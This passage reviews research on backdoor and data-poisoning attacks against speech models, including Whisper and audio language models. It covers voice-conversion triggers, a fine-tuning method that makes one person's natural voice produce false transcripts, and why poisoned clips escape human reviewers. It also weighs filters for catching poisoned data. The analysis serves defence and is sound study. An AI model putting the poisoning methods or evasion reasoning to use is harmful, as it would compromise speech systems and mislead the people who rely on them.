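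Success rates varied widely. The highest was 98.9%, on ECAPA-TDNN with Chinese speech and neutral delivery as the trigger. On English speech at the 10% poisoning rate, they ranged from 82.0% to 95.3% for the same network and from 52.4% to 76.3% for X-vectors, an older and simpler one. One X-vectors result fell to 45.2% at the lower poisoning rate. All three networks did much worse on RAVDESS, and Schoof and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size of only 1,440 spoken recordings.

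Clean accuracy was at least 86.4%, but the clean test set contains no sad speech, because every sad recording left in the dataset is poisoned. The figure therefore excludes the people whom the backdoor affects most. The triggered test clips are real recordings of sad people, so an attack success rate of 95% also means that the model misidentifies 95% of innocent speakers who sound sad. If the trigger is a common emotion, ordinary users would soon activate the backdoor by accident.

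The two studies differ on which emotions make good triggers. Sad and neutral speech worked best in the main datasets of Schoof and colleagues, while happy speech, one of the best triggers in *EmoAttack*, was among the worst. They suggest that their models confused happiness with surprise because the two sound similar. This would be the same kind of interference that Cai and colleagues found between similar voices. Surprised recordings kept their correct labels, so if they resemble the happy ones, the network is trained to give similar sounds different labels. In *EmoAttack*, nearly all the clean clips were neutral, so converted angry or happy speech stood out. How much a trigger differs from the rest of the data probably matters more than how intense the emotion is. On RAVDESS, anger and fear worked best, which is further evidence against a fixed ranking of emotions.

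### Changing only part of a clip

In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang and colleagues changed the timbre of only some frames in each clip. They call this a "timbre leakage attack", but it is unrelated to the accidental leakage of the source speaker's voice that affects voice converters.

The method resembles kNN-VC but replaces only some of the frames. A clustering algorithm groups frames that sound alike, and the attack replaces each frame in one group with the average of the most similar frames from recordings of the trigger speaker. There can be at most one group per 300 milliseconds of speech, so a one-second command has at most three. The altered part is therefore often a third of the word or more, although it is described as a leak.

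Huang and colleagues expected a partial change to be harder to detect than a full conversion. On each of four command models, the partial change needed 50 more poisoned clips than their rerun of the whole-clip attack, for example 350 instead of 300 on ERes2Net. The two attacks' success rates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on every network. Huang and colleagues again ran the rival baseline themselves, but needing more clips is a disadvantage of their own method, which makes this result easier to believe. The position of the altered frames, whether at the beginning, middle or end of the word, made no significant difference.

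Small differences between these success rates mean little, because the paper lists results for the single-voice partial attack twice, and on one network the two results differ by 1.8 percentage points (99.13% and 97.33%).

Huang and colleagues also planted three backdoors at once. With ordinary training on the poisoned data, the success rate was between 97.13% and 98.80%, and each voice required 400 to 450 clips. They then changed the training procedure in two ways. The first change removes the part of a backdoor training step that would make the model worse on clean clips. The second is meta-learning, which here means training the model on a range of backdoors so that it can learn new ones quickly.

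With both changes, three of the four networks needed fewer clips per voice (300 to 350), and success rates rose to between 98.20% and 99.67%. In a test with five voices, meta-learning accounted for most of the reduction in clips, while removing the conflicts mainly raised the success rate. Huang and colleagues could add another backdoor to a finished model with 250 to 280 clips, or three more with about 250 each. With six backdoors in the model, the three new ones still worked at least 95.93% of the time.

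These improvements require the attacker to control which clips the model trains on at each stage and how its parameters are updated, which takes much more than access to the data. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with this control, who either uploads a finished model to a public repository or breaks into a company's servers and replaces the model there. Such an attacker has many other ways to plant a backdoor, including setting weights by hand, so saving a hundred poisoned clips is a minor advantage. The improved attacks threaten people who download a trained model. Developers who train their own model on a poisoned dataset face only the version with ordinary training, where the attacker needs about 400 more clips for each extra voice.

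## What the classifier learns and what sets the backdoor off

A poisoned clip differs from the clean clips both in having the trigger speaker's voice and in having been synthesised by a converter. The training data normally contain neither real recordings of the trigger speaker nor converted clips in other voices, so a network can fit the data by responding to the voice, to traces of the converter, or only to the combination. Once the model is in use, a backdoor that responds to the voice alone would activate whenever the trigger speaker talks, and one that responds to the traces alone would activate on anything the converter produces.

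### The activation test

Ye and colleagues tested this directly on RawNet3, a speaker recognition network that takes raw waveforms. They planted three backdoors, each using a single reference sentence by a different speaker from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings. They then tried to set off each backdoor with three kinds of clip: clips converted using another sentence by the same speaker, clips converted into other people's voices, and the trigger speaker's real recordings. The table gives the attack success rates.

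| Test clips | Backdoor for speaker 1 | Backdoor for speaker 2 | Backdoor for speaker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to speaker 1, new sentence | 97.33% | 1.56% | 0.22% |
| Converted to speaker 2, new sentence | 1.34% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Converted to speaker 3, new sentence | 7.74% | 0% | 92.33% |
| Converted to speaker 4 | 1.04% | 0.89% | 0.07% |
| Converted to speaker 5 | 0% | 12.13% | 0% |
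| Real recordings of the trigger speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A new sentence by the trigger speaker worked at least 92% of the time, so the model responds to something that the converter, FreeVC, takes from any sentence by that speaker, not just to the sound of one reference recording. This may include the effects of the microphone and room as well as the voice, because two recordings by one audiobook reader probably share both.

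The backdoor must respond to more than FreeVC's traces, because FreeVC also produced the clips in other voices, and ten of their twelve success rates are below 2%. The two exceptions, 12.13% and 7.74%, may come from voices that resemble the trigger voice, though Ye and colleagues did not measure the resemblance. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions, yet speaker 3's voice set off speaker 1's backdoor in 7.74% of cases, while speaker 1's voice set off speaker 3's in only 0.22%.

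The trigger speaker's real recordings never set off the backdoor, so the natural voice is not enough either. Ye and colleagues report this without explaining it. The simplest explanation for the whole table is that the network needs the voice and the traces together, but this is an inference, and the experiment does not establish it. As a rough model, suppose that the network adds up two kinds of evidence and outputs the target label if

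$$a v + b c > \tau$$

- $v$ is the similarity of the clip's voice to the trigger voice, from 0 to 1.
- $c$ is the strength of the converter's traces, from 0 to 1.
- $a$ and $b$ are the weights that the network gives to the two kinds of evidence, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

In every poisoned training clip, $v$ and $c$ are both close to 1, so training only requires that $a + b$ exceed $\tau$. If $a$ and $b$ are each smaller than $\tau$, neither the real voice nor the traces alone will activate the backdoor. A converted clip in a fairly similar voice will sometimes reach the threshold, which is consistent with the 12% for speaker 5.

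### Could the imitation simply be poor?

Another possible explanation is that FreeVC imitates the trigger speaker badly, and the network learned the timbre of the imitation, which differs from the real person's. This could happen even if the converter left no other traces in the audio.

Published ratings of FreeVC give this some support. In *FreeVC* (2022), 15 listeners rated the similarity of converted speech to the intended speaker on a five-point scale. The average was 3.80 when both speakers were in the converter's training data and 2.83 when neither was. The second case is probably the relevant one for speakers from LibriSpeech. In a later evaluation, *GenVC* (2025), listeners gave FreeVC 3.48, and FreeVC's output had an average embedding similarity of 0.878 to the intended speaker, out of a maximum of 1.

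According to *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024), converted speech often falls in the same part of the embedding space as the intended speaker's own speech. If RawNet3 had learned only a region around the converted voice, some real recordings would probably have fallen in it too. Poor imitation alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the 0% on all three backdoors, although Ye and colleagues do not report how many real recordings they tried.

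There is also good evidence that networks can learn a synthesiser's traces. In *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms* (2023), Zhang, Yi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four types of vocoder had produced a recording. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, was 98.4%. It also distinguished four copies of the same vocoder that differed only in the random starting point of their training, with a score of 95.7%. *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) used such traces to detect synthetic speech with RawNet2, a raw-waveform network from the same family as RawNet3. A network that works on spectral features may learn these traces too, since Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier cepstral coefficients instead of the waveform.

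Converters can also leave remnants of the original speaker. *Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks* (2022) found that a speaker model can be trained to identify the source speaker of a converted clip. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) recovers the source speaker's voiceprint using a network branch that identifies the conversion method. In *Who is Speaking Actually?* (2023), a standard speaker verification model matched only 1.84% of clips from the converter AutoVC to their source speakers, about the rate expected by chance. These results are compatible if the remnants are too faint for an ordinary speaker model to detect but a model trained on converted speech can learn them. The remnants differ between poisoned clips, so the classifier cannot use them to predict the target label, but they make converted clips less like the trigger speaker's real recordings.

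Another difference is that the real recordings in the activation test were audiobook readings, while the poisoned clips kept the words and much of the delivery of celebrity interviews. A cleaner experiment would run the trigger speaker's real recordings through FreeVC with the same person as source and reference. This would add the converter's traces without changing the speaker, so activation would show that the real recordings had lacked those traces (or a slight distortion of the voice).

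A second experiment would imitate the same trigger voice with a different converter, since Ye and colleagues used only FreeVC. *Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks* gives some reason to expect that this would set off the backdoor some of the time. Its model became better at tracing clips from an unfamiliar converter to their source speakers as its training included more converters, so different converters must leave some of the same traces in the audio.

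### When natural speech does set off the backdoor

In *You Are the Trigger*, a person's ordinary, unconverted speech activates the backdoor. This attack differs from the one with the 0% result above in its models, the attacker's access and the content of the poisoned data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The models output text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Some, such as Whisper and Parakeet, only transcribe speech, while others, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, are language models that accept audio directly and answer in text. The attacker controls the fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, but cannot access the recordings that people later submit.

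Fine-tuning has two phases. Transcription training encourages a model to ignore who is speaking, and the first phase partly reverses this. For Whisper, it adds a second task, naming the speaker, to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. The attacker then removes the part of the network that names the speaker, but the changes to the rest of the model remain. In the second phase, the model trains on 20 minutes of the chosen person's speech, all labelled with the same false transcript, together with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Only 2 of the 20 minutes are real in the main experiments. A text-to-speech system generates the other 18 in a clone of the person's voice.

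All tests used real recordings from sessions that were not in the training data. With Judi Dench's voice, the backdoor succeeded on 97.0% of clips on Parakeet, 92.4% on the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model and 77.4% on the smaller one, compared with 90.2% on Whisper-medium. Success rates for four other voices depended heavily on the model, averaging 86.8% on Whisper-large but 25.9% on Whisper-small and between 18.0% and 32.0% on the four audio language models.

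Natural speech probably sets off the backdoor here mainly because the poisoned data includes both real and synthetic clips of the same person, with the same false transcript. A rule that requires traces of a synthesiser would fail on the real clips. Ye and colleagues' poisoned data contained no real speech by the trigger speaker, so nothing in training discouraged such a rule. The type of model seems less important, because Schoof and colleagues also used real speech to poison the data in their study of emotional triggers, and real speech then set off backdoors in ordinary speaker classifiers.

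Synthetic speech still helped. With only the 2 real minutes, repeated to fill the 20, the backdoor succeeded on 72.6% of clips on Whisper-medium. Adding the 18 synthetic minutes raised this to 90.2%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs with synthetic speech had a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points. Since no run can exceed 100%, one of them must have succeeded on about 74% of clips and the other two on about 97% or more. The synthetic speech therefore made a large difference in two runs and almost none in the third. The paper also gives 83.5% for what appears to be the same setting, which would make the average gain smaller. The comparison did not include synthetic speech alone, which would have been the closest match to the activation test on RawNet3.

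An analysis of Whisper-medium's internal features supports the idea that a network can distinguish a real voice from its imitation. After both phases of training, real recordings of Judi Dench, cloned recordings of her and recordings of other people formed three separate clusters. The model gave real and cloned speech the same transcript but represented them differently. The clusters overlapped when the model received the same total amount of training without the first phase.

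The researchers also tested whether these features cause the backdoor to activate. They took 16 real clips that set off the backdoor in the model with both phases but not in the model without the first phase. When they copied the output of one late layer from the two-phase model into the other model, 12 of the 16 clips produced the false transcript. Copying the output of any layer after the first few in the opposite direction stopped the backdoor from activating. The sample is small and deliberately selected, but this intervention is stronger evidence than a plot of clusters.

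The fixed-transcript attack still worked without the first phase, with a success rate of 84.9%, but the model made more mistakes on clean speech and the backdoor activated more often for the wrong people. The first phase mattered more on a harder task, in which the model had to reverse the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing a negation. The success rate on that task was 35.0% with the first phase and 12.6% without it.

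#### Similar voices

A backdoor that responds to natural speech can also activate on speakers other than the chosen person. On recordings of randomly chosen speakers from VoxCeleb2, the collection that supplied the chosen voices, Whisper-medium produced the false transcript for Judi Dench's backdoor 1.7% of the time. For a harder test, the researchers took the 16 speakers whose embeddings were most similar to each chosen person's and tested 20 clips of each speaker.

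Naomi Watts's backdoor on Whisper-medium activated on 10.9% of these clips, and the activations came from 10 of the 16 speakers. Michael Sheen's almost never activated on anyone else's voice. Judi Dench's activated on 2.8% of the clips on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large, where it also worked better on her own voice (99.5%). False activations tended to come from a few people. On Whisper-large, for example, two speakers accounted for all 22 false activations among those who shared Dench's accent. Embedding similarity did not fully explain which speakers set off the backdoors, and resemblance did not fully explain the exceptions on RawNet3 either.

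The two audio language models learned a trigger much looser than one person's voice or voices similar to it. On FLEURS, a set of clean recordings unrelated to the attack, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model produced the false transcript for 26.1% of clips and the larger one for 19.5%.

### What command models learn

Because a command model should ignore differences between voices, a wider range of voices might trigger its backdoor than triggered RawNet3's. Ye and colleagues did not run their activation test on command models, and the evidence for those models is less direct.

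Attacks with several trigger voices provide some evidence that the network can learn the voice itself. In their 2023 experiment, Cai and colleagues used one converter for all three trigger voices, so the network could not use the converter's common traces to choose among the three target labels. It had to use the voice, and it chose correctly in more than 92% of cases. But a command model trained with a single trigger voice does not have to tell converted voices apart, so it may rely more on the traces.

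Huang and colleagues' partial conversions cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the processing traces either, because their vocoder resynthesised the whole clip, including the frames whose timbre they had left unchanged.

#### One cluster for every word

Cai and colleagues also ran 2,500 clips from the ten-command dataset through a backdoored ResNet-18 and recorded each clip's features, the numbers that enter the network's final layer. They then plotted each clip as a point on a plane using t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together. Clean clips formed one cluster per command, while poisoned clips formed a single cluster regardless of the word spoken.

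The researchers conclude that the network learns the trigger's features and ignores the ordinary ones. The plot is consistent with this, but any successful attack would probably group the poisoned clips in some such way, because the final layer has to give them all the same label. ResNet-18 also doesn't always ignore the word in a converted clip. In the all-to-all attack, it had to recognise the word to output the next label, and it did so about 90% of the time. The network probably ignores the word only when the word doesn't help it predict the poisoned label.

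The plot also doesn't show what causes the cluster, because it includes no clips in other converted voices and no real recordings of the trigger speaker. Defenders can use the separation whatever its cause, and some training-data filters check for it.

#### Why networks differ

In 2022, Cai and colleagues suggested that the converted voice worked better than the ultrasonic pulse on some networks because it lasts the whole clip. For ResNet18, they attributed the loss of local details to the averaging near the end of the network and to its shortcut connections, which let information bypass layers.

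This is conjecture, and their 2023 results make it less convincing. With 1% of the data poisoned, a little over 200 clips, the pulse succeeded 98.61% of the time on an LSTM, one point less than the converted voice. On ResNet-18, the pulse did better than the converted voice, at 99.33% against 97.57%. If these networks do lose local details, at most they need more poisoned clips to learn a short trigger.

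### Playing the clip through a loudspeaker

In 2023, Cai and colleagues tested whether a converted clip still sets off the backdoor when played over the air. They played converted clips through computer speakers at roughly conversational volume, recorded them with a smartphone half a metre away, and gave the recordings to the poisoned command models.

The converted voice triggered the backdoor 80% of the time on average across the four networks, compared with 97% when the researchers submitted the files directly. Their other trigger, a raised pitch with a short high-pitched signal, fell from 93% to 53%. They attribute most of that drop to the equipment, which may not capture high-pitched sounds well. Timbre is spread over the whole recording and a wide range of frequencies, so ordinary audio equipment should preserve it better than a single high tone.

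Enough of a converter's traces may survive playback to help activate the backdoor on the smartphone. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to synthetic speech, their classifier still identified the vocoder with an F1 score of 98.2%, and with added reverberation the score was 86.0%. The 80% figure therefore doesn't establish that command models respond mainly to the voice.

The natural-voice backdoor in *You Are the Trigger* held up similarly in simulations. On Whisper-medium, its success rate fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise and to 83.5% with moderate reverberation. Restricting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to 53.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the three training runs must have ranged from almost no success to almost complete success. Some of the models evidently relied on frequencies that a telephone removes, while at least one did not.

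The loudspeaker test used only single commands played at one short distance. Cai and colleagues do not report how accurately the models recognised clean commands played the same way, so some of the drop from 97% to 80% may have occurred because the models recognise re-recorded speech less well in general. They also did not test speaker recognition, where the activation test suggests a backdoor can depend on more than the voice.

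## Why the poisoned clips are hard to notice

Converted clips are hard to notice because the attacker has replaced the originals, so a person inspecting the dataset has nothing to compare them with. Each clip on its own is just a recording of someone saying a word. Anyone who heard a converted clip straight after its original would notice that the speaker had changed, and software can detect the change too. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used a speaker verification system to check whether poisoned clips could have come from the same speakers as their originals, and converted clips did very badly.

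### What a reviewer hears

Voice conversion keeps the words intelligible, so the poisoned clips pass the most basic check a reviewer can make. It also adds no foreign sound, such as a whistle or an electronic tone, that a reviewer might question. The reviewer hears a human voice, which is what a speech dataset should contain.

Voice conversion also changes the whole clip, so no untouched speech remains to make the change stand out. A trigger that lasts a tenth of a second is easier to notice because the speech on either side of it is untouched.

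Speech datasets also make things easier for the attacker. A spoken command lasts about a second, which leaves little time for an odd breath or an unnatural melody to catch the ear. The collections contain many speakers, so an unfamiliar voice is not suspicious. And poisoned clips are rare. If the poisoning rate is $p$, a reviewer who plays $m$ randomly chosen clips hears at least one poisoned clip with probability

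$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If 1% of the training clips are poisoned, a reviewer who plays 50 clips at random has about a 40% chance of hearing at least one poisoned clip, and a reviewer who plays 300 has about a 95% chance. The smallest attack that Cai and colleagues tried in 2022 used 50 poisoned clips in a training set of about 21,300. A reviewer would have to play almost 1,300 of those clips, or about 21 minutes of audio, for a 95% chance of hearing a poisoned one. A patient reviewer is therefore likely to hear poisoned clips, and the attack stays hidden only if the reviewer doesn't recognise them.

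### The listening tests

Four studies of backdoor attacks asked people to listen to converted clips.

| Study | Listeners | Clips per listener | Task | Result for converted clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | 20 students | 10 poisoned, 10 clean | Tell the two kinds apart | No student could |
| Ye and colleagues, 2023 | 10 | 10 clean, and the same 10 after conversion | Judge whether the content matches and whether anything sounds abnormal | Content always matched, nothing abnormal |
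| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | 10 | 5 per attack | Judge whether the clip sounds natural | 100% natural |
| Yao and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | 30 poisoned, and their clean originals | Judge content and normality, rate from 0 to 5 | 3.94 for timbre, 3.98 for emotion (clean speech: 4.12) |

Only the 2022 test asked listeners to pick out the poisoned clips, which makes it the most relevant of the four. Cai and colleagues report that "100% of the volunteers could not distinguish" the two kinds, but not how many clips each student classified correctly. If they meant that no student did significantly better than guessing, a student would have needed at least 15 correct answers out of 20 to count as distinguishing them, and someone who is right 70% of the time would fall short more often than not. Pooling all 400 answers would have revealed a much smaller ability, but the paper doesn't give the total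 number correct. The students had also qualified by passing the College English Test, which Chinese universities use for learners of English, so native speakers might have noticed more.

Ye and colleagues used clips from VoxCeleb1 and asked listeners whether the clips sounded abnormal. This is an easier test to pass, because speech can be recognisably synthetic without sounding abnormal, particularly when the real clips are celebrity interviews recorded in varied conditions. The listeners heard each clip in both voices and presumably noticed the change of speaker, but the researchers didn't ask them about it.

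The 2023 naturalness test has a similar weakness. The ultrasonic pulse also scored 100% because nobody can hear it, although it is obvious in a spectrogram. The pitch attack by Cai and colleagues scored 98%.

Yao and colleagues collected *mean opinion scores*, which average the marks that listeners give to individual clips. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), the usual scale runs from 1 to 5, so scores on a scale from 0 to 5 are not directly comparable with those in other papers. In Yao and colleagues' study, the pitch attack scored 3.72 and BadNets 3.67. Timbre conversion lowered the score by 0.18 points compared with clean speech, two fifths of the drop caused by BadNets.

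Yao and colleagues conclude that timbre and emotional conversion barely reduce speech quality, but they give no error margins. If each average rests on 300 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap of 0.04 between the two kinds of conversion could then easily be chance, but the gap of 0.18 between clean and timbre-converted speech would probably reflect a real loss of quality that listeners heard. The paper does not specify whether each person heard 30 clips per attack or 30 altogether. If it was 30 altogether, even the larger gap could be chance. *SPBA*, which shares several authors with that study, used the same design with ten listeners and reached the same conclusion about timbre conversion.

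### How much fifty judgements can prove

In the 2023 naturalness test, ten people judged five converted clips each and found no fault in any of them. This doesn't mean that the true rate of faults is zero. If a listener would find fault with a share $q$ of such clips, the chance that $n$ independent judgements all come out favourable is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

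$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. For 50 judgements, it gives a limit of 6%. If an attacker converted 213 clips, as in the earlier example, and about a dozen had an audible fault, a test with 50 judgements would find none of the faults about one time in twenty. Ye and colleagues' listeners made 100 judgements of converted speech, which reduces the limit to 3%.

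These limits assume that the judgements are independent, which they are not, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and a faulty clip is likely to sound faulty to several people. If all ten listeners in the 2023 test heard the same five clips, which the paper does not specify, the test covered only five conversions. With $n = 5$, the upper limit from the exact formula is 45% of converted clips having a fault that these listeners would notice. The true figure is probably much lower, but the test can't establish that.

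### How well people recognise synthetic speech

Perfect results like these are unusual in research on synthetic voices. In a large experiment for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs' software to clone the voices of 220 speakers. They played single clips to 300 people and asked whether each voice was real. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The three earlier studies they cite, which used older synthesis, found accuracies between 70% and 80%.

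Listeners in Barrington's experiment called real recordings synthetic about a third of the time. In the 2023 tests by Cai and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, nobody called a clean clip unnatural or abnormal. People evidently apply a much stricter standard when they know that some of the voices are fake, so the perfect scores probably depend largely on what listeners were asked. A reviewer who suspects poisoning would apply a standard closer to that of Barrington's participants.

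Even suspicious listeners can miss synthetic speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with clones of 40 speakers from VCTK, the collection that also supplied the trigger voices for Cai's group. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human. In a repeat with 50 other listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners judged only about 40% of the voices that the software had invented to be human. Lavan and colleagues had removed noise and breaths from every clip and regenerated clones with obvious faults, so their result applies to synthetic speech that somebody has already checked.

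Accuracy was even lower in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), in which Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the study used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so one or two misleading voices could have produced this result. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that accuracy varies widely between studies. The lowest figure it lists is 16%, for recordings that mix real and fake speech, so the partial conversions of Huang and colleagues may be especially hard to detect by ear. Training can improve listeners' accuracy, but replaying a clip or spending longer on it seems to make little difference. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided listening is not enough under realistic conditions.

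None of these experiments used poisoned training clips. The clones came from text-to-speech systems and mostly spoke whole sentences. Two findings by Barrington and colleagues suggest that converted commands are harder to recognise. First, listeners did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech, whereas a command is a single prescribed word, about a fifth as long as the average clip in their study. Second, the best listeners paid attention to the pace of speech, and a converted clip generally keeps the timing of a real recording. However, the converters in the backdoor studies of 2022 and 2023 were older than the commercial software in these experiments and may have left more audible faults.

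Imperfect recognition is much less useful when poisoned clips are rare. Suppose a reviewer with the average accuracy of Barrington's listeners checks 10,000 clips, of which 100 are poisoned. The reviewer flags 61 of the poisoned clips, but also about 3,230 real ones. Only about one in 54 flagged clips is poisoned, and the reviewer can't tell which one by listening.

### Quality scores and suspiciously clean audio

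Listening tests take time, so researchers also use software that predicts how people would rate a recording. One such program, NISQA, is a neural network that scores a recording from 1 to 5 without comparing it to the clean original. Ye and colleagues found that their BadNets pattern lowered the NISQA score considerably, while converted clips scored better. They say this is because the converter improves the quality of the speech. That is plausible for VoxCeleb1, because a converter synthesises the recording again and may not reproduce all the noise of the original interview.

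But predicted quality and human judgement can differ widely. Xiong and colleagues recreated the pitch attack that listeners had called natural 98% of the time, using the same five-semitone shift on speaker recognition data. The altered recordings averaged 1.85 on NISQA, compared with 4.07 for clean speech, and only 1.1% scored above 3. Perhaps NISQA's scores fall too far when pitch is raised, or perhaps the ten listeners of 2023 were very lenient with one-second commands. The 3.72 from Yao's listeners suggests that both are partly true. Xiong and colleagues did not score converted voices, so it is unclear whether those would show a similar gap.

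If conversion does clean up the audio, the improvement could help reveal the poisoned clips. In a collection of noisy interviews, clips with hardly any background noise would look odd, especially if they were all labeled with the same speaker's name. A reviewer could sort the clips by predicted quality and listen to the best ones first.

This would work less well if many genuine clips are equally clean, and Ye and colleagues report only average scores, which don't show how many are. The clue would probably be weak in a dataset of carefully recorded read speech. High quality also doesn't prove that a clip is synthetic, although *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* notes that listeners in some evaluations rated synthetic speech as more natural than real recordings.

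People already use noise to judge whether a recording is real, with mixed success. In the naturalness experiment by Barrington and colleagues, all listeners correctly classified the same six recordings, which were all real and had audible background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. But background noise had no significant effect on accuracy across the whole experiment, and the researchers advise listeners to ignore it.

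### Listening without the labels

Listeners in all four backdoor studies judged how the clips sounded, but not whether the labels were correct. In the basic attack, most of the labels are wrong (192 of 213 in the earlier example), so a reviewer who sees the label while listening could notice the error without recognising the speech as synthetic. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that users who come across such clips may discover the attack this way. One wrong label could pass for an ordinary annotation mistake, but several wrong labels on clips in the same voice would be harder to explain.

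To spot a poisoned clip in speaker recognition data, a reviewer has to compare it with other recordings under the same name. People are fairly good at this. In a second experiment with 304 listeners, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of real recordings by different people, matched for vocal similarity. The median listener mistook them for the same person only 11% of the time. A cloned voice next to the real person's fooled listeners in about 80% of cases, but the basic attack puts the trigger speaker's voice under somebody else's name without imitating that person. A reviewer who compares the recordings should therefore usually hear that one of them doesn't belong. Clean-label poisoning of spoken commands avoids the mismatch between clip and label but makes the backdoor less reliable.

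## Finding poisoned clips before training

A developer can prevent a model from learning the backdoor by finding and removing enough of the poisoned clips before training. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that this requires access to the poisoned data. The filter also has to check the files that the training program reads, rather than an earlier copy. Ye and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker is an insider at the company that trains the model. A customer who filters the dataset before uploading it would then find nothing, because the insider alters the clips afterwards.

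Researchers have hardly tested such filters on speech. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a gap in backdoor defences for speech recognition, and Wang and colleagues call defences for audio "still in their infancy". The table lists the main options and the kinds of audio trigger with published results.

| Filter | What it measures | What it flags | Known tests on audio backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word check | The word that a separate recogniser outputs | Clips labelled as a different word | None |
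| Voice check | How similar the voices under one label are | Clips in a different voice | None |
| Synthetic-speech detector | How likely a clip is to be synthetic | Clips above a threshold | None |
| Activation clustering | How a class splits into two groups inside the trained network | One of the two groups | Added claps |
| Spectral signatures | Distance from the class average in one direction | The clips with the highest scores | Added claps, 100 clips from a test of partly converted voices |
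| Representation clustering | The labels of clips with similar features | Clips whose label is in the minority | Added claps, whistles, barks and music |

### Comparing the word with its label

In the basic attack on spoken commands, a converted clip still contains the word "go" but is labelled "stop". The developer can find such clips by running a separate speech recogniser over the dataset and flagging every clip where its output differs from the label. A person can also check the clips against their labels by ear, but more slowly.

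The recogniser should work well on converted speech, because voice conversion keeps the words intelligible. The check misses a relabelled clip only if the recogniser mistakes its word for the target label. In the earlier example, with 213 converted clips among about 21,300, the check should find nearly all of the 192 that the attacker relabelled. It would miss the other 21, which are recordings of "stop" that kept their correct label.

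The recogniser must be trained on other data. One trained on the poisoned dataset would also learn the backdoor, so it would output "stop" for the converted clips and match their labels. Training on 90% of the dataset and checking the other 10% doesn't solve this, because most of the poisoned clips would still be in the training portion.

The check cannot detect clean-label poisoning, because the word and the label agree in every poisoned clip. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions a filter for clean-label attacks on images. It compares an item's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space, but it is designed for images altered so that their features resemble another class. A converted "left" still resembles other recordings of "left", so its neighbours would probably have the same label and the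 filter would keep it.

### Comparing the voices under a label

For speaker recognition, the developer has to check the voice instead of the word. An independent model computes a speaker embedding $e_i$ for each clip, and the filter calculates its average similarity to the other $n-1$ clips under the same name:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A low value means that the clip sounds unlike the rest, and the filter flags it.

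Comparing recordings under the same speaker's name to find the least similar ones works only if most of them are genuine. TIMIT, one of the datasets that Ye and colleagues attacked, has ten sentences per speaker. Poisoning 1% of it puts up to 57 clips in the trigger voice under one person's name, so the genuine recordings become the minority and have the lowest similarity scores. Counting the recordings exposes this attack, because one speaker has more than 60 and nobody else has more than ten. In a dataset where the number of recordings varies a lot between speakers, the developer would have to look for names with recordings in two distinct voices.

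Huang and colleagues say that speaker verification software could expose the changes of timbre in earlier attacks before training starts. They give this as a reason to prefer their own partial conversion, but they did not test the software on either kind of attack.

Developers could also look for poisoned command data by grouping the clips by voice and counting the labels in each group. Contributors to a command dataset normally record several words, but the trigger voice in the example has 213 clips, all labelled "stop". If labels were independent of the voice and all ten were equally common, the chance that even 20 clips in one voice would share a label would be about $10 \times 0.1^{20}$, or $10^{-19}$. Because this check can work even when the labels are correct, it could also catch clean-label poisoning, in which the trigger voice says only "left". The main difficulty is that one-second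 clips contain little speech for computing an embedding, so the grouping would be imprecise.

### Synthetic-speech detectors

A synthetic-speech detector is a classifier trained on real and synthetic recordings. It gives each clip a score, and the developer flags clips whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic clips but also flags more real ones. Researchers often summarise a detector by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the fraction of synthetic clips it misses equals the fraction of real clips it flags. This threshold is rarely a good one for finding poison, because real clips far outnumber poisoned ones and even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

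Converted speech contains traces that a classifier can learn, but Zhang and colleagues tested their vocoder classifier on the same types of vocoder it was trained on. A developer checking a dataset doesn't know which converter an attacker used, so the important figure is a detector's accuracy on converters it wasn't trained on. The ASVspoof challenges, public competitions for these detectors, therefore include synthesis methods that are absent from the training data.

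A detector that did well there might still do poorly on poisoned commands, which are much shorter than the sentences in most detection research. Ye and colleagues tested only fine-tuning as a defence, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues included a synthetic-speech detector among the defences they tested.

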